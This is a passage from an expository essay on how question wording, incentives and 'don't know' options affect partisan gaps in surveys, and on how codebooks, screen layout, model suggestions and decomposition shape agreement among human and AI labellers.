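Kahan then tried the same approach on climate change, with the same 2,000 people. Most of his questions began with "Climate scientists believe that" or similar words. Some had correct answers that would suit someone worried about global warming, such as that it will flood many coastal regions. Others had correct answers that would suit a sceptic, such as that it will *not* increase the risk of skin cancer.

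When people said what they themselves believed, their answers showed the usual partisan gap. Among people with average scores on the science test, a liberal Democrat had close to an 80 percent chance of saying that the earth was warming mainly because of human activity, and a conservative Republican had less than a 20 percent chance. The gap was wider among people with higher scores, at 90 percent versus 13 percent.

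On the new questions, the gap between left and right almost vanished. Most people in both groups knew that scientists think carbon dioxide raises temperatures, and more than 70 percent of conservative Republicans with average scores knew that scientists expect coastal flooding. People who believed in human-caused warming scored no higher overall than people who didn't. Kahan concluded that the usual question about global warming measures "who one is", whereas his questions measure what people know.

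But both sides also gave many of the same wrong answers. About 80 percent of liberal Democrats and 70 percent of conservative Republicans thought climate scientists expect global warming to cause more skin cancer. Only about 10 percent of either group knew that melting the ice at the North Pole would not raise the sea level, because that ice is already floating. In general, people usually recognized the harms scientists expect, but often thought scientists expected other harms too. Later results from the Cultural Cognition Project showed the same pattern among both believers and disbelievers in human-caused warming.

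Kahan thinks most people were following a general feeling that global warming is bad. If so, many who got the flooding question right did not know the answer either. The new wording greatly increased agreement between the parties, but much of that agreement came from a shared habit of attributing every alarming claim to scientists. Someone with this habit who was checking AI answers would approve a false claim about skin cancer, and a colleague from the other party would probably approve it too.

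The words "climate scientists believe" may also have done less to reduce the partisan gap than they seem to have. Several of the statements took the disputed claim for granted, because they were about what "human-caused global warming" *will* do, not whether humans are causing it. Surveys that ask directly whether scientists agree that humans are warming the planet still find a large partisan gap. Kahan thinks this is because people on the right take the question as an insult. Mentioning scientists is evidently not enough to remove the conflict when the question is still about whose side is right.

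In a 2013 survey of 1,466 people in four counties of southeast Florida, where rising seas threaten the water supply, residents were as divided as other Americans over the causes of climate change, but they agreed overwhelmingly that local officials should help find ways to reduce the risk from rising sea levels. The counties, whose commissions included both Republicans and Democrats, adopted a joint plan with 110 measures. Kahan belonged to a team that advised them, so he had a personal interest in this account. The question of what to do about the sea level is plainly a substitute for the question of what is causing it to rise, but it may be the better one for a county planner to ask.

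### Paying people to be right

If people know the right answer but give the one that flatters their party, paying them for accuracy should change their answers. Prior and colleagues tested this in two national surveys, with 618 people in 2004 and 1,511 in 2008. Each survey asked five factual questions on topics such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the share of people without health insurance. In 2004, some respondents got $1 for each correct answer. In 2008, a third got $2 per correct answer, a third got no incentive, and a third read a short appeal that said, among other things, "These are questions for which there are right and wrong answers."

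Both the money and the appeal significantly reduced the differences between the parties. Respondents had at most a minute to answer each question, which left little time to look anything up. Prior and colleagues concluded that many people treat factual questions about the economy as questions of opinion unless something persuades them not to.

The appeal is a good example of a clarifying rewording because it tells people what kind of question they are answering without changing the question or its correct answer. Unlike a payment, it can also be used with questions whose answers nobody knows yet. But the appeal also asked people to try hard and promised to show them how many answers they had got right, so it did more than clarify. People who saw it spent a median of 22 seconds on the instructions, compared with 9 seconds for people who saw only the ordinary introduction.

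Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, also paid people for saying "don't know". If a question has three possible answers and a correct one earns $1, a blind guess earns about 33 cents on average, so people with no idea may as well guess, and they guess in their party's favor. If "don't know" pays 40 cents, they earn more on average by admitting it unless they are more than 40 percent sure of an answer. In the second experiment, paying for correct answers alone reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans by about 60 percent, and paying for "don't know" as well reduced it by about 80 percent.

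Paying people for correct answers may not reveal what they believe. Someone who distrusts official statistics can still work out which answer earns the money and give it. Peterson and Iyengar, among others, have argued that more of the partisan gap is sincere than these experiments suggest.

Econlib (2013), an economics site, published a different objection to an early version of the study by Bullock and colleagues. Voters lose almost nothing by being wrong, because one vote hardly ever decides an election. Real elections therefore resemble the surveys without payments, so it is little comfort that voters would give better answers for money. Annotators who provide human feedback are in much the same position as the unpaid respondents if their pay does not depend on being right. Developers could mix in some questions with known answers and pay for accuracy on those, although annotators who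 recognise the test questions might be careful only on them.

### Don't know, and the names of parties

Survey designers can also let people admit ignorance without paying them to do so. The Institute for Policy Research's *How Does Partisanship Shape Voters’ Perception of the Facts?* quotes Bullock as saying that the partisan gap "collapses" when people get even slight encouragement to say "I don't know". The most detailed recent evidence shows a smaller effect.

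*A Measurement Gap?* (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2025) analysed a 2017 experiment with 1,253 people recruited online. The experiment asked nine questions with two possible answers, on subjects such as Barack Obama's birthplace, voter fraud and the measles vaccine. In the version closest to commercial polls, people were 35 percentage points more likely to get a question right if the correct answer suited their party. When the researchers added a "don't know" option and asked people not to guess, the gap fell to 21 points. Removing background information made no further difference, nor did removing statements such as "Some people believe Barack Obama was not born in the United States".

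The gap shrank because people gave 15 to 17 points fewer correct answers when the correct answer was welcome to their party. Some who would have guessed correctly now said they didn't know. When the correct answer was unwelcome, people gave it about as often as before. The new format is a better measure of what people know, but it produced fewer correct answers per person.

Shen and colleagues then asked people to rate each statement from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true), and counted an answer as knowledge only if the person was completely sure of it. This cut the gap from 22 points to 10. They read this as evidence that much of the gap comes from ignorant people guessing in their party's favour. In a second experiment, however, almost nobody met this standard. On a question about greenhouse gases, 22 percent of people for whom the answer was unwelcome and 30 percent of those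 for whom it was welcome chose the correct answer from a list. Under the strict scoring, those figures were about 1 percent and 0. There can hardly be a gap when almost nobody counts as knowing the answer, so this result is weak evidence about whether the parties agree.

The clearest wording effect in their work came from naming a party. In July 2012, a national survey asked about 2,000 people whether unemployment had gone up, down or stayed the same since the 2010 elections. Half were told that Republicans regained control of Congress in those elections, and half that Democrats kept control of the Senate. The correct answer to both versions was "down." Democrats were 4 points more likely than Republicans to get it right in the Republican version and 20 points more likely in the Democratic version.

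A telephone survey in Texas two months later found gaps of 9 and 29 points for the two versions, and 16 points when the question named neither party. The sample was too small to show that the neutral version really differed from the one that mentioned Republicans. Even so, it is better not to mention a party unless the question is about one, and this advice is easy to follow.

### Agreeing with the statement, and reacting to a word

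Many surveys ask people whether they agree with a statement, but some people tend to agree with whatever they read, a tendency survey researchers call acquiescence. Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, asked people in the United States and China about both a claim and its opposite. They found that acquiescence had inflated estimates of how many people hold false or conspiratorial beliefs by up to 50 percent. Acquiescence was also more common among people with stronger ideological views, so it exaggerated the link between ideology and false beliefs.

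Researchers can correct for people's tendency to agree by reversing the statement for half of the respondents. In an invented example, crime has fallen, but 30 percent of one half of the sample agree that it has risen. In the other half, 90 percent agree that it has fallen and 10 percent disagree. If the tendency to agree is equally strong in both halves, the average of 20 percent is a better estimate of the share who are wrong than either figure alone. It does not show which individuals were just being agreeable.

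Acquiescence may also account for part of Kahan's results. Most people got a question right when the correct answer was to affirm a risk and wrong when it was to deny one. People who said "true" to everything would produce the same pattern, even if they had no feelings about the climate. But acquiescence can't be the whole explanation, because only about half of people agreed with the true statement that global warming will have positive as well as negative effects. It also would not explain the effect of adding "according to the theory of evolution", since the correct answer is "true" with or without those words.

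Changing a single word can shift reported opinion more than any of these formats. The General Social Survey asks Americans whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on various things. In the mid-1980s, 20 to 25 percent said it spent too little on "welfare", but about 64 percent did when the question used the phrase "assistance to the poor" instead.

This is partly a question of value, so neither figure is an error. The two wordings also differ in meaning. "Welfare" makes many Americans think of particular programmes and of recipients who they suspect could work, while "assistance to the poor" refers to people in need without specifying how to help them. Someone could consistently want more help for the poor and less welfare. An official deciding on the budget of an existing programme would learn more from a question that described who qualifies and what they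 receive, because any remaining disagreement would be about the same programme.

### Why the two sides differ

Kahan argues that any gap that remains after clearer wording arises because people reason in a way that protects their standing in their group. One person's opinion about global warming has no effect on the climate, but they could lose friends by holding an opinion their group rejects. So it makes sense for that person to use their intelligence to defend what their group believes. This would explain why the gap over global warming was widest among people who scored well on the science test.

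The best-known experiment on this idea is *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters, Dawson and Slovic, 2017). It showed 1,111 Americans the results of a fictional study. Some saw a trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

Most people see that 223 is the largest number and conclude that the cream works. But 75 percent of those who used it got better, compared with 84 percent of those who didn't use it, so the cream did harm. People who were good with numbers were much more likely to notice this.

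Other participants saw the same numbers relabeled as a comparison of crime in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. With these labels, numerate people did well mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Highly numerate people were 45 percentage points more likely to get the right answer if it suited their politics, and less numerate people were 25 points more likely. Kahan and his colleagues inferred that numerate people accept the obvious but wrong answer if they like it, and use their skill to look for another if they don't.

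This second part of the finding has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand repeated the experiment on five contentious issues with a large probability sample of Americans (*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, 2023). People again read the tables more accurately when the result suited their politics, but those who were better with numbers were more accurate whether they liked the result or not.

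Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have also questioned whether such experiments show that people are protecting an identity. Democrats and Republicans start with different beliefs about guns, and it can be sensible for people to look harder at a conclusion they have reason to doubt, as in the experiments on belief bias.

Bayes' rule shows how far this can go. Suppose one person thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a policy works and another thinks there is a 20 percent chance. Both read a favourable study, which they consider three times as likely to appear if the policy works as if it doesn't. The rule multiplies each person's odds by three:

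first person: odds of 4 to 1 become 12 to 1, or 92 percent

second person: odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4, or 43 percent

Both people have moved in the same direction and by the correct amount, yet they still disagree. If the second person instead thinks the researchers would have published a favourable result whatever they found, the result gives them no information and they stay at 20 percent. The gap between the two then grows from 60 points to 72, though both are being reasonable given what they believe about the source.

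Tappin, Pennycook and Rand tried to separate the two explanations in three studies, published as *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (2021). They measured what people already believed about the facts and controlled for it statistically. Political identity still had an effect, but the effect was no stronger in people who reasoned well. The influence of earlier beliefs, however, did tend to grow with reasoning ability. Both explanations are therefore partly right, but it is hard to be sure how much each contributes, because a few survey questions can't capture everything a person already believes.

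### What each account predicts about rewording

If people answer to protect a political identity, the remedy is to keep the question from sounding like a test of loyalty. Leaving out party names or asking what scientists have concluded should help, but giving people more evidence should do little good. If people are instead updating their beliefs reasonably from different starting points, they should still disagree about the facts however the question is worded, but they should be able to agree about what a given source says. Evidence from a source that both sides trust should bring them closer.

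The evolution and climate questions fit both accounts. A religious person may feel freer to say what the theory of evolution claims, as Kahan thinks, or may know what it claims and consider it false. The effect of naming a party is similarly ambiguous. It may prompt party loyalty, but it also gives useful information to someone who doesn't know what happened to unemployment and believes that one party usually manages the economy badly.

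Neither account fully explains the large effect of payments. People who sincerely believe something false, whether because of their identity or their sources, should keep saying it when money is at stake. The effect suggests that many respondents had no firm belief, and rewording seems most likely to help them.

The accounts differ more sharply about evidence. In an experiment that Kahan describes, 90 people in Perth, Australia, rated how far they agreed that carbon dioxide emissions cause climate change. Those who had just heard that 97 percent of climate scientists accept this averaged 4.4 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the rest. Ordinary updating would predict this difference. Kahan replies that campaigners had publicised the same message in the United States for about ten years, at great expense, and that poll results had hardly changed.

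His objection is a good reason to expect little from a slogan, especially one that people mostly hear from politicians they dislike. It is weaker evidence about how people reason, because well-funded campaigns were attacking the scientists at the same time and could have cancelled out the slogan's effect. A judge who reads a neutral summary of the evidence in a quiet room is in a situation more like the Perth experiment than an American election. Researchers have since tried something similar with contested claims about COVID-19, using debates between AI systems instead of a summary.

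## Experiments on the instructions given to labellers

Survey questions are usually only a sentence or two long, but people who label data for AI systems often work from much longer instructions. These guidelines, or codebooks, define each label and explain how to handle difficult cases. Researchers have experimented with the wording of the instructions, the layout of the screen and the suggestions shown to labellers. Most labelling tasks have no independent answers to check against, so the experiments mainly measure how much labellers agree with each other.

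### Personal opinions or a written standard

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) describes an early experiment in which 60 people labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups of 20. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" with detailed guidelines. The third answered the same question as the second, with only a short definition of hate speech.

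| Question and guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa, like alpha, corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. In the third group, asking about criteria instead of feelings made no difference by itself. This group disagreed about mostly the same posts as the first, so its members had probably relied on their own opinions. People agreed only when they had guidelines that explained the criteria in detail.

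### How agreement varies between concepts

A much larger study has since compared many concepts instead of one. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated labelling tasks from 14 published political science studies. For each study, they chose one concept and drew 100 texts at random. Three people and 13 language models then labelled every text yes or no, using identical codebooks. The three people were the authors, PhD students trained in political science. They did no practice round and didn't discuss difficult cases, because the models had no chance to do either.

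Agreement between the three coders varied enormously. These are nine of the 14 concepts:

| Concept | Texts | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | Messages in a laboratory election | 98.7% | 0.87 |
| Taxes | Survey answers about climate policy | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| Fiscal policy | World Bank loan conditions | 88.0% | 0.73 |
| Moral rhetoric | Party manifestos | 84.7% | 0.46 |
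| Gun control | Editorials and letters | 72.0% | 0.41 |
| Commercial issues | Interviews with diplomats | 90.0% | 0.37 |
| An adversary's domestic politics | Cold War government papers | 64.0% | 0.27 |
| Enforcement of smoking bans | Newspaper paragraphs | 70.0% | 0.22 |
| Emotive rhetoric | Parliamentary speeches | 53.3% | −0.02 |

For emotive rhetoric, coders had to decide whether a speech used emotionally charged words to evoke feelings. They disagreed about one speech that praised a colleague's "distinguished record" of campaigning for her local hospital. The language is warm, but British MPs routinely talk about one another this way. The raw agreement implies that all three coders gave the same label to only about 30 of the 100 speeches, compared with about 25 if each had tossed a coin.

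Coders agreed less about whether a paragraph concerned the enforcement of smoking bans than they did about moral rhetoric, even though smoking bans are more concrete. One paragraph described a proposed ban in a town in Georgia, including fines of $50 to $250. The codebook classed such cases as borderline unless implementation or penalties were "central", but coders had to decide for themselves what counted as central.

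### Why rare labels lower alpha

Coders agreed much more often about commercial issues than about gun control, yet alpha was slightly lower for commercial issues. This is because few of the diplomats' interviews were about commerce. Working backwards from the published figures, about 9 percent of the labels for commercial issues were yes. At that rate, two people labelling at random would disagree on only about 16 percent of texts. For gun control, where the labels were more evenly balanced, they would disagree on about 47.5 percent. Alpha compares the actual disagreement with these figures:

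commercial issues: α = 1 − (0.10 ÷ 0.159) ≈ 0.37

gun control: α = 1 − (0.28 ÷ 0.475) ≈ 0.41

A rare label doesn't always produce a low alpha. Negative campaigning was even rarer, at about 5 percent of labels, but the coders disagreed on only two of 100 messages. If they had disagreed on ten and given the same number of yes labels, alpha would have fallen to about 0.34, even though any two coders would still have agreed 93 percent of the time. Disagreement on a few texts can therefore change alpha substantially. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) reports a similar case, in which three annotators were unanimous on 84 percent of items but kappa was only 0.25, with a margin of error that included zero. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, recommends reporting such margins and examining where annotators disagree.

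A low alpha matters even when annotators agree about most answers. If a developer wants to find the few harmful answers among thousands of harmless ones, agreement about the harmless ones doesn't help much. Alpha is low in such cases because annotators often disagree about the harmful ones.

### The same texts divide people and models

Nakamura and colleagues examined whether the texts that are hard for people are also hard for models. They called a text clear if two of the coders agreed about it and ambiguous if they didn't, then compared each model's label with the third coder's. Guessing would give 50 percent agreement. In the seven tasks with higher alphas, models agreed with the third coder on 89 percent of clear texts and 66 percent of ambiguous ones. In the other seven tasks, they agreed on 81 and 65 percent.

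The models also disagreed more with one another about texts that split the coders. In both groups of tasks, the increase was about the same as going from one of the 13 models dissenting on every second text to two dissenting on every text.

More expertise did not remove the difficulty. For two of the tasks, specialists with doctorates in political science labelled 20 texts each, half of which were texts on which the models had disagreed. The specialists agreed with one another 93 percent of the time on the texts where the models had agreed, but only 60 percent on the others. The three coders agreed with one another at exactly the same rates on these texts.

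Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity in the texts or the codebooks, and that a model isn't necessarily wrong when it disagrees with a person. In the tasks with higher alphas, alpha averaged 0.61 between coders and 0.47 to 0.64 between the coders and each model except the oldest. In the other tasks, it averaged 0.28 between coders and 0.29 to 0.44 between the coders and those same models.

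These results don't show that models or people label texts correctly. Judges may disagree about a text because it is hard, even if it has a right answer, as the mammography problem does. They may also agree on a wrong answer, and the text will then look clear. The comparison may slightly favour the models, because GPT-5.5, one of the 13, drafted the codebooks, though the authors then checked the drafts against the original articles.

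Another 165 people, recruited online, each labelled 20 texts for one task. They also disagreed more about the texts that had divided the models. They agreed with the three coders less than the models did, with an average alpha of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the models. Education, political knowledge and interest in the news did not reliably predict who would do better. In the tasks that the specialists also labelled, the online workers agreed with one another only 60 percent of the time on the texts that everyone else found easy. That looks more like inattention than ambiguity, so clearer instructions may not help much.

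### Rewriting a codebook

If ambiguous instructions cause disagreement, clearer ones should reduce it. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on the task about Cold War government papers, in which coders decided whether a passage was mainly about an adversary's domestic politics or about military matters. Many passages were about both. One discussed diplomatic steps to stabilise Angola's border with Zaire, but warned that military aid to Angolan rebels might provoke attacks on Zaire. With the original codebook, agreement between coders (alpha) was about 0.27. One of the researchers wrote a more detailed codebook, all three coders labelled the same texts again, and alpha rose to 0.64.

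The authors describe the new codebook as having clearer definitions, more explicit rules and advice on mixed passages. But the definitions and rules in their appendix are almost the same in both versions, and the main addition is four worked examples. One political example describes Iranians' rage against the Shah, and one military example discusses possible ground attacks on bases in Cambodia. The examples may therefore account for most of the new codebook's effect.

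The coders may also have agreed more because they had seen the texts before and because one of them had written the new instructions. The online workers provide a better test, because the researchers assigned them to one codebook or the other at random. Alpha was 0.05 among the ten workers with the original codebook and 0.36 among the twelve with the revised one. Agreement with the three coders rose only from 60 to 66 percent, which could easily be chance. So the new codebook helped people who had never seen the texts agree with one another, but it is less clear that it brought them closer to the authors' interpretation.

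Higher agreement would be of little use if the new codebook had replaced the original concept with another. After the revision, however, the coders disagreed with the original study's labels about as often as they disagreed with one another. If they had all adopted a different concept, they would probably have disagreed with those labels more. This suggests that the revision clarified the original question, although the original labels may contain mistakes too.

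The longer codebook did not help every judge. Two of the smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, agreed with the coders less after the revision. The written list of skin features had similarly mixed effects, helping some doctors and hindering others.

Nakamura and colleagues compared results from a revised codebook for only one task, but other projects have reported similar gains. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments with unstated parts, and alpha rose from 0.10 to 0.41 over four rounds as the researchers refined the guidelines. In *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025), two people who had taught English agreed much more about what to highlight after a major rewrite of the relevant guidelines. But the annotators in both projects also gained practice between rounds, and the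 two teachers discussed their disagreements, so better wording may explain only part of the improvement.

Labellers can still disagree when their instructions are detailed. Nakamura and colleagues used other researchers' codebook to label 100 sentences from British party manifestos as economic, social or neither. Their average agreement (alpha) was 0.51, compared with 0.45 for the six experts who had used the codebook originally. The corresponding figures for a second codebook, on whether a sentence was nostalgic, were 0.55 and 0.56. Both codebooks included definitions and examples, but agreement was well below the 0.8 that researchers usually want.

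### The layout of the screen

People's labels can change even when the instructions stay the same. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, recruited 917 Americans in late 2022 to label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Everyone read the same definitions and saw the same examples, but the researchers assigned them at random to one of five layouts:

| Layout | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
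|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

People applied each label least often when both appeared on one screen. They were free to tick both, but may have felt that one was enough. Kern and colleagues suspect that this layout is the most common in practice because it takes the fewest clicks. When people went through all the tweets twice, once for each label, they used a label more often if it came first, perhaps because they were tired by the second pass.

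Kern and colleagues then trained a separate language model on the labels from each layout. The model trained on the single-screen labels was the worst at predicting which tweets people would call offensive. But models did no better on labels from the layout they were trained on than on labels from the others. The layouts may therefore have mainly changed how readily people applied a label, rather than what they considered hate speech.

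The result is harder to interpret for hate speech than for a question of fact. Any difference in labels between layouts is error if each tweet has one correct label, but if several labels are defensible, a developer who changes the layout is unknowingly choosing between them.

Labels still depend on how the task is designed when newer models replace people. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven language models in 12 reasonable versions of the task. The definitions stayed the same, but the versions differed in such things as whether the models also had to state their confidence. The models were consistent but still sensitive to these differences. Nakamura and colleagues gave seven models 64 versions of each codebook, made by leaving out different parts. Most of the models changed their labels more often on texts the human coders had disagreed about.

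### Showing a model's suggestion

Annotators sometimes see a model's suggested label beside the question and can accept or reject it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the effect of these suggestions with 410 annotators. Most annotators labelled quotes from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, using 20 labels such as "Family & Friends" and "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people read each quote, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

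When people worked without suggestions, only 40 percent of their majority labels matched GPT-4's. When they saw GPT-4's suggestions, the overlap was between 81 and 87 percent. The overlap with labels that all five people chose rose from 8 to 38 percent when the suggestions were already highlighted. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI system made little difference.

The model also looked much better when scored against these labels. On F1, a measure that falls when a model misses labels or wrongly adds them and equals 1 when it makes no mistakes, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. The score of another model, Llama, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators had seen its own suggestions. The two models' labels matched each other with a score of only 0.62, so each group of annotators had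 moved towards the particular model whose suggestions it saw.

The suggestions would also have changed what a health department learned from the conversations. "Basing decisions on data" had four quotes without suggestions, the fewest of any personal motive for vaccination, and 19 with text suggestions from GPT-4.

Annotators felt more confident when they had suggestions, but they were no faster. They took an average of 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although they spent part of the extra time rating how helpful the suggestions were. There were no independent answers to check the labels against, so it is unclear whether the suggestions made them better or worse. Schroeder and colleagues caution that specialists might be more willing than online workers to reject a suggestion.

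A model's suggestions may sometimes correct mistakes. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on what texts reveal about their speakers, annotators labelled more than 10,000 items, and a model found examples they had missed. One was an Italian remark, "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which hints at the speaker's diet. The annotators saw the model's labels only after giving their own first judgement, a sensible precaution that preserves a record of what they thought before the model could influence them.

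### Agreement and real differences of opinion

Strict instructions may produce agreement by suppressing real differences of opinion. The 20 people in Röttger's experiment who followed detailed guidelines may have disagreed about hatred just as much as those who gave their personal opinions, but their labels would not have shown it.

Some of these differences follow group lines, so they clearly reflect more than carelessness. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely to rate social media comments as toxic. In another study they cite, people in eight countries disagreed widely about the harm of sexually explicit language, but in all eight they saw support for mass murder as very harmful. An instruction that makes everyone give the same answer about explicit language would hide real disagreement among the people who use the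 product.

Röttger and colleagues reply that the purpose of the data should determine the instructions. A researcher who wants to know what people find hateful should ask annotators for their own views and expect them to differ. A company that has to apply one policy to millions of posts needs labels that follow the policy, even when the annotators disagree with it. Leaving this unsettled is the worst choice, because the labels will then neither represent people's opinions properly nor follow a consistent rule.

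Some researchers deliberately write broad instructions. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) describes a video-labelling task in which people looked for anything anomalous. The researchers defined "anomalous" loosely in the instructions and said they expected annotators to disagree.

The reply is correct but incomplete. "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and "Does this post meet the criteria?" are different questions, much as asking whether humans evolved differs from asking what the theory of evolution says. Whether the second is a clearer version of the first or a substitute for it depends on what the developer wanted to know, as it did when "informative" replaced "helpful".

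But someone still has to write the policy, and that person's opinion then replaces those of the annotators. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that this can exclude minority views, but point out that written guidelines at least let other people see the standard and challenge it. This helps only if the developer publishes the guidelines, and even then readers may struggle with guidelines as long as the 300 pages that a Facebook whistleblower shared in 2021.

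The objection is much weaker for technical concepts. Few people have a personal stake in whether a Cold War memorandum counts as political or military, so clarifying the rule probably didn't suppress anyone's values. It is much harder to know how much of the disagreement over words such as "hateful", "harmful" and "helpful" comes from confusion.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, they argue that developers should treat labelling like any other kind of measurement, by first defining the concept, then designing questions that measure it, collecting the labels, and finally checking whether the labels are both repeatable and correct. Agreement is evidence that labels are repeatable, but not that they are correct.

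Harvey and colleagues list five sources of labelling problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and annotator identity. When labelling hate speech, for example, an annotator might click the wrong button, find the rule unclear or lack the context needed to judge a post. Two annotators might also have different values, or one might recognise an insult that the other has never heard. These problems look the same in an agreement score but need different remedies. Clearer wording helps when the rule is unclear, but an annotator who lacks context needs to see more of the conversation.

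Asking annotators to record which guideline they applied to each item, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes, can help researchers tell these apart. If two annotators cite different guidelines for the same item, the guidelines may conflict. If they cite the same guideline and still disagree, it may be vague, or one annotator may have misapplied it.

Some texts will remain ambiguous however good the guidelines are. Nakamura and colleagues warn that a rule such as "if unclear, answer no" would increase agreement but make the labels less faithful to the concept. They suggest reporting a range instead:

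lowest possible share of yes = clear yeses ÷ all texts

highest possible share of yes = (clear yeses + ambiguous texts) ÷ all texts

If 30 posts out of 100 are clearly hateful, 50 clearly aren't and 20 could go either way, the share of hateful posts is between 30 and 50 percent. Someone still has to decide which posts are ambiguous, and the authors advise including any post for which another label would be defensible. For a concept like emotive rhetoric, where the coders disagreed on about 70 speeches out of 100, the range might be too wide to be of much use.

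## Experiments that split a verdict into smaller questions

Unlike clarifying a codebook, decomposition replaces the single verdict on each text with several smaller judgements. Someone first chooses the smaller questions, such as whether an AI system's answer is accurate, complete and polite. Judges then consider each question separately, and a rule combines their judgements, perhaps by adding up points or by rejecting anything inaccurate. This could help when a question is too big to think about all at once. But the smaller questions may leave out something important or be as hard to judge as the original, and a bad rule can combine good judgements into a wrong verdict.

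### The Denver bullet dispute

In 1974, the Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, because the old bullets too often failed to stop people from shooting back. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and others objected that hollow-point bullets were just outlawed "dum-dum" bullets and would cause far worse injuries. Both sides found ballistics experts to support them. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) recounts how two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, helped settle the dispute.

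Hammond and Adelman separated two questions that the public argument had mixed up. What a police bullet ought to do is a question of value, and what a particular bullet does to a body is a question of fact. They asked the policymakers which effects mattered and got three answers: how likely the bullet was to stop someone from returning fire, how likely it was to cause serious injury, and how likely it was to harm bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on all three, without having to say which bullet the city should buy. A formula of this kind combined the ratings:

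score = w₁ × stopping power − w₂ × risk of serious injury − w₃ × risk to bystanders

The weights (w₁, w₂ and w₃) express how much each effect matters. The policymakers couldn't agree on them, so Hammond and Adelman suggested making them equal. This led to a bullet that had more stopping power than the standard one and was less likely to cause injury than either the standard bullet or the one the police had recommended. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

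A bullet's stopping power depends mainly on how wide the entry wound is, while the two risks depend mainly on how far the bullet penetrates. A more effective bullet therefore need not be more harmful, which was hard to see while people were arguing for or against particular bullets.

The study is a single case with no comparison group, and everyone accepting the bullet doesn't prove it was the best choice. The equal weights weren't neutral either. The risks of serious injury and of harm to bystanders rose and fell almost together, so giving each a third of the weight gave about two thirds to penetration. Someone who cared most about protecting police officers could reasonably have objected. But the ratings had left much less to argue about. According to Dawes, all but eight of the bullets were worse than some alternative on either stopping power or harm and no better on the other measure,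 so any weights would have picked one of those eight.

Dawes also presents evidence that the choice of weights often matters less than people expect. In five studies, putting the relevant variables on a common scale and adding them up gave better predictions than human judges did. For example, judges' predictions of graduate students' grades in Illinois had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, compared with 0.60 for the equally weighted sum. Different weights tend to produce similar rankings. Even if X and Y are unrelated, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80.

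This holds less well when the parts conflict, as when more of one good thing means less of another. And nobody can check a trade-off between police safety and injuries against later events, as they can with grades. The Denver method gives a good answer to the factual question and shows people exactly what they still disagree about. *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge* argues more generally that people who fail to separate the two kinds of question waste knowledge and have unnecessary disputes.

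### Splitting an estimate

To find out whether decomposition makes people more accurate, researchers need questions with known answers. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, asked 280 people to estimate quantities such as the number of car accidents in the United States each year. They assigned some people at random to give a single estimate and others to estimate several components, which they then multiplied. Errors are expressed as ratios, so an estimate that is twice or half the true value scores 2, and a perfect estimate scores 1. These are seven of the ten quantities:

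| Quantity | True value | Typical error, single estimate | Typical error, split estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents a year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat production, bushels | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US, square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
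| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Splitting the question reduced the error for five of the six quantities in the millions or billions but increased it for three of the four small ones. Some of these differences could be due to chance, but those for car accidents, wheat, area and Argentine immigrants are probably too large.

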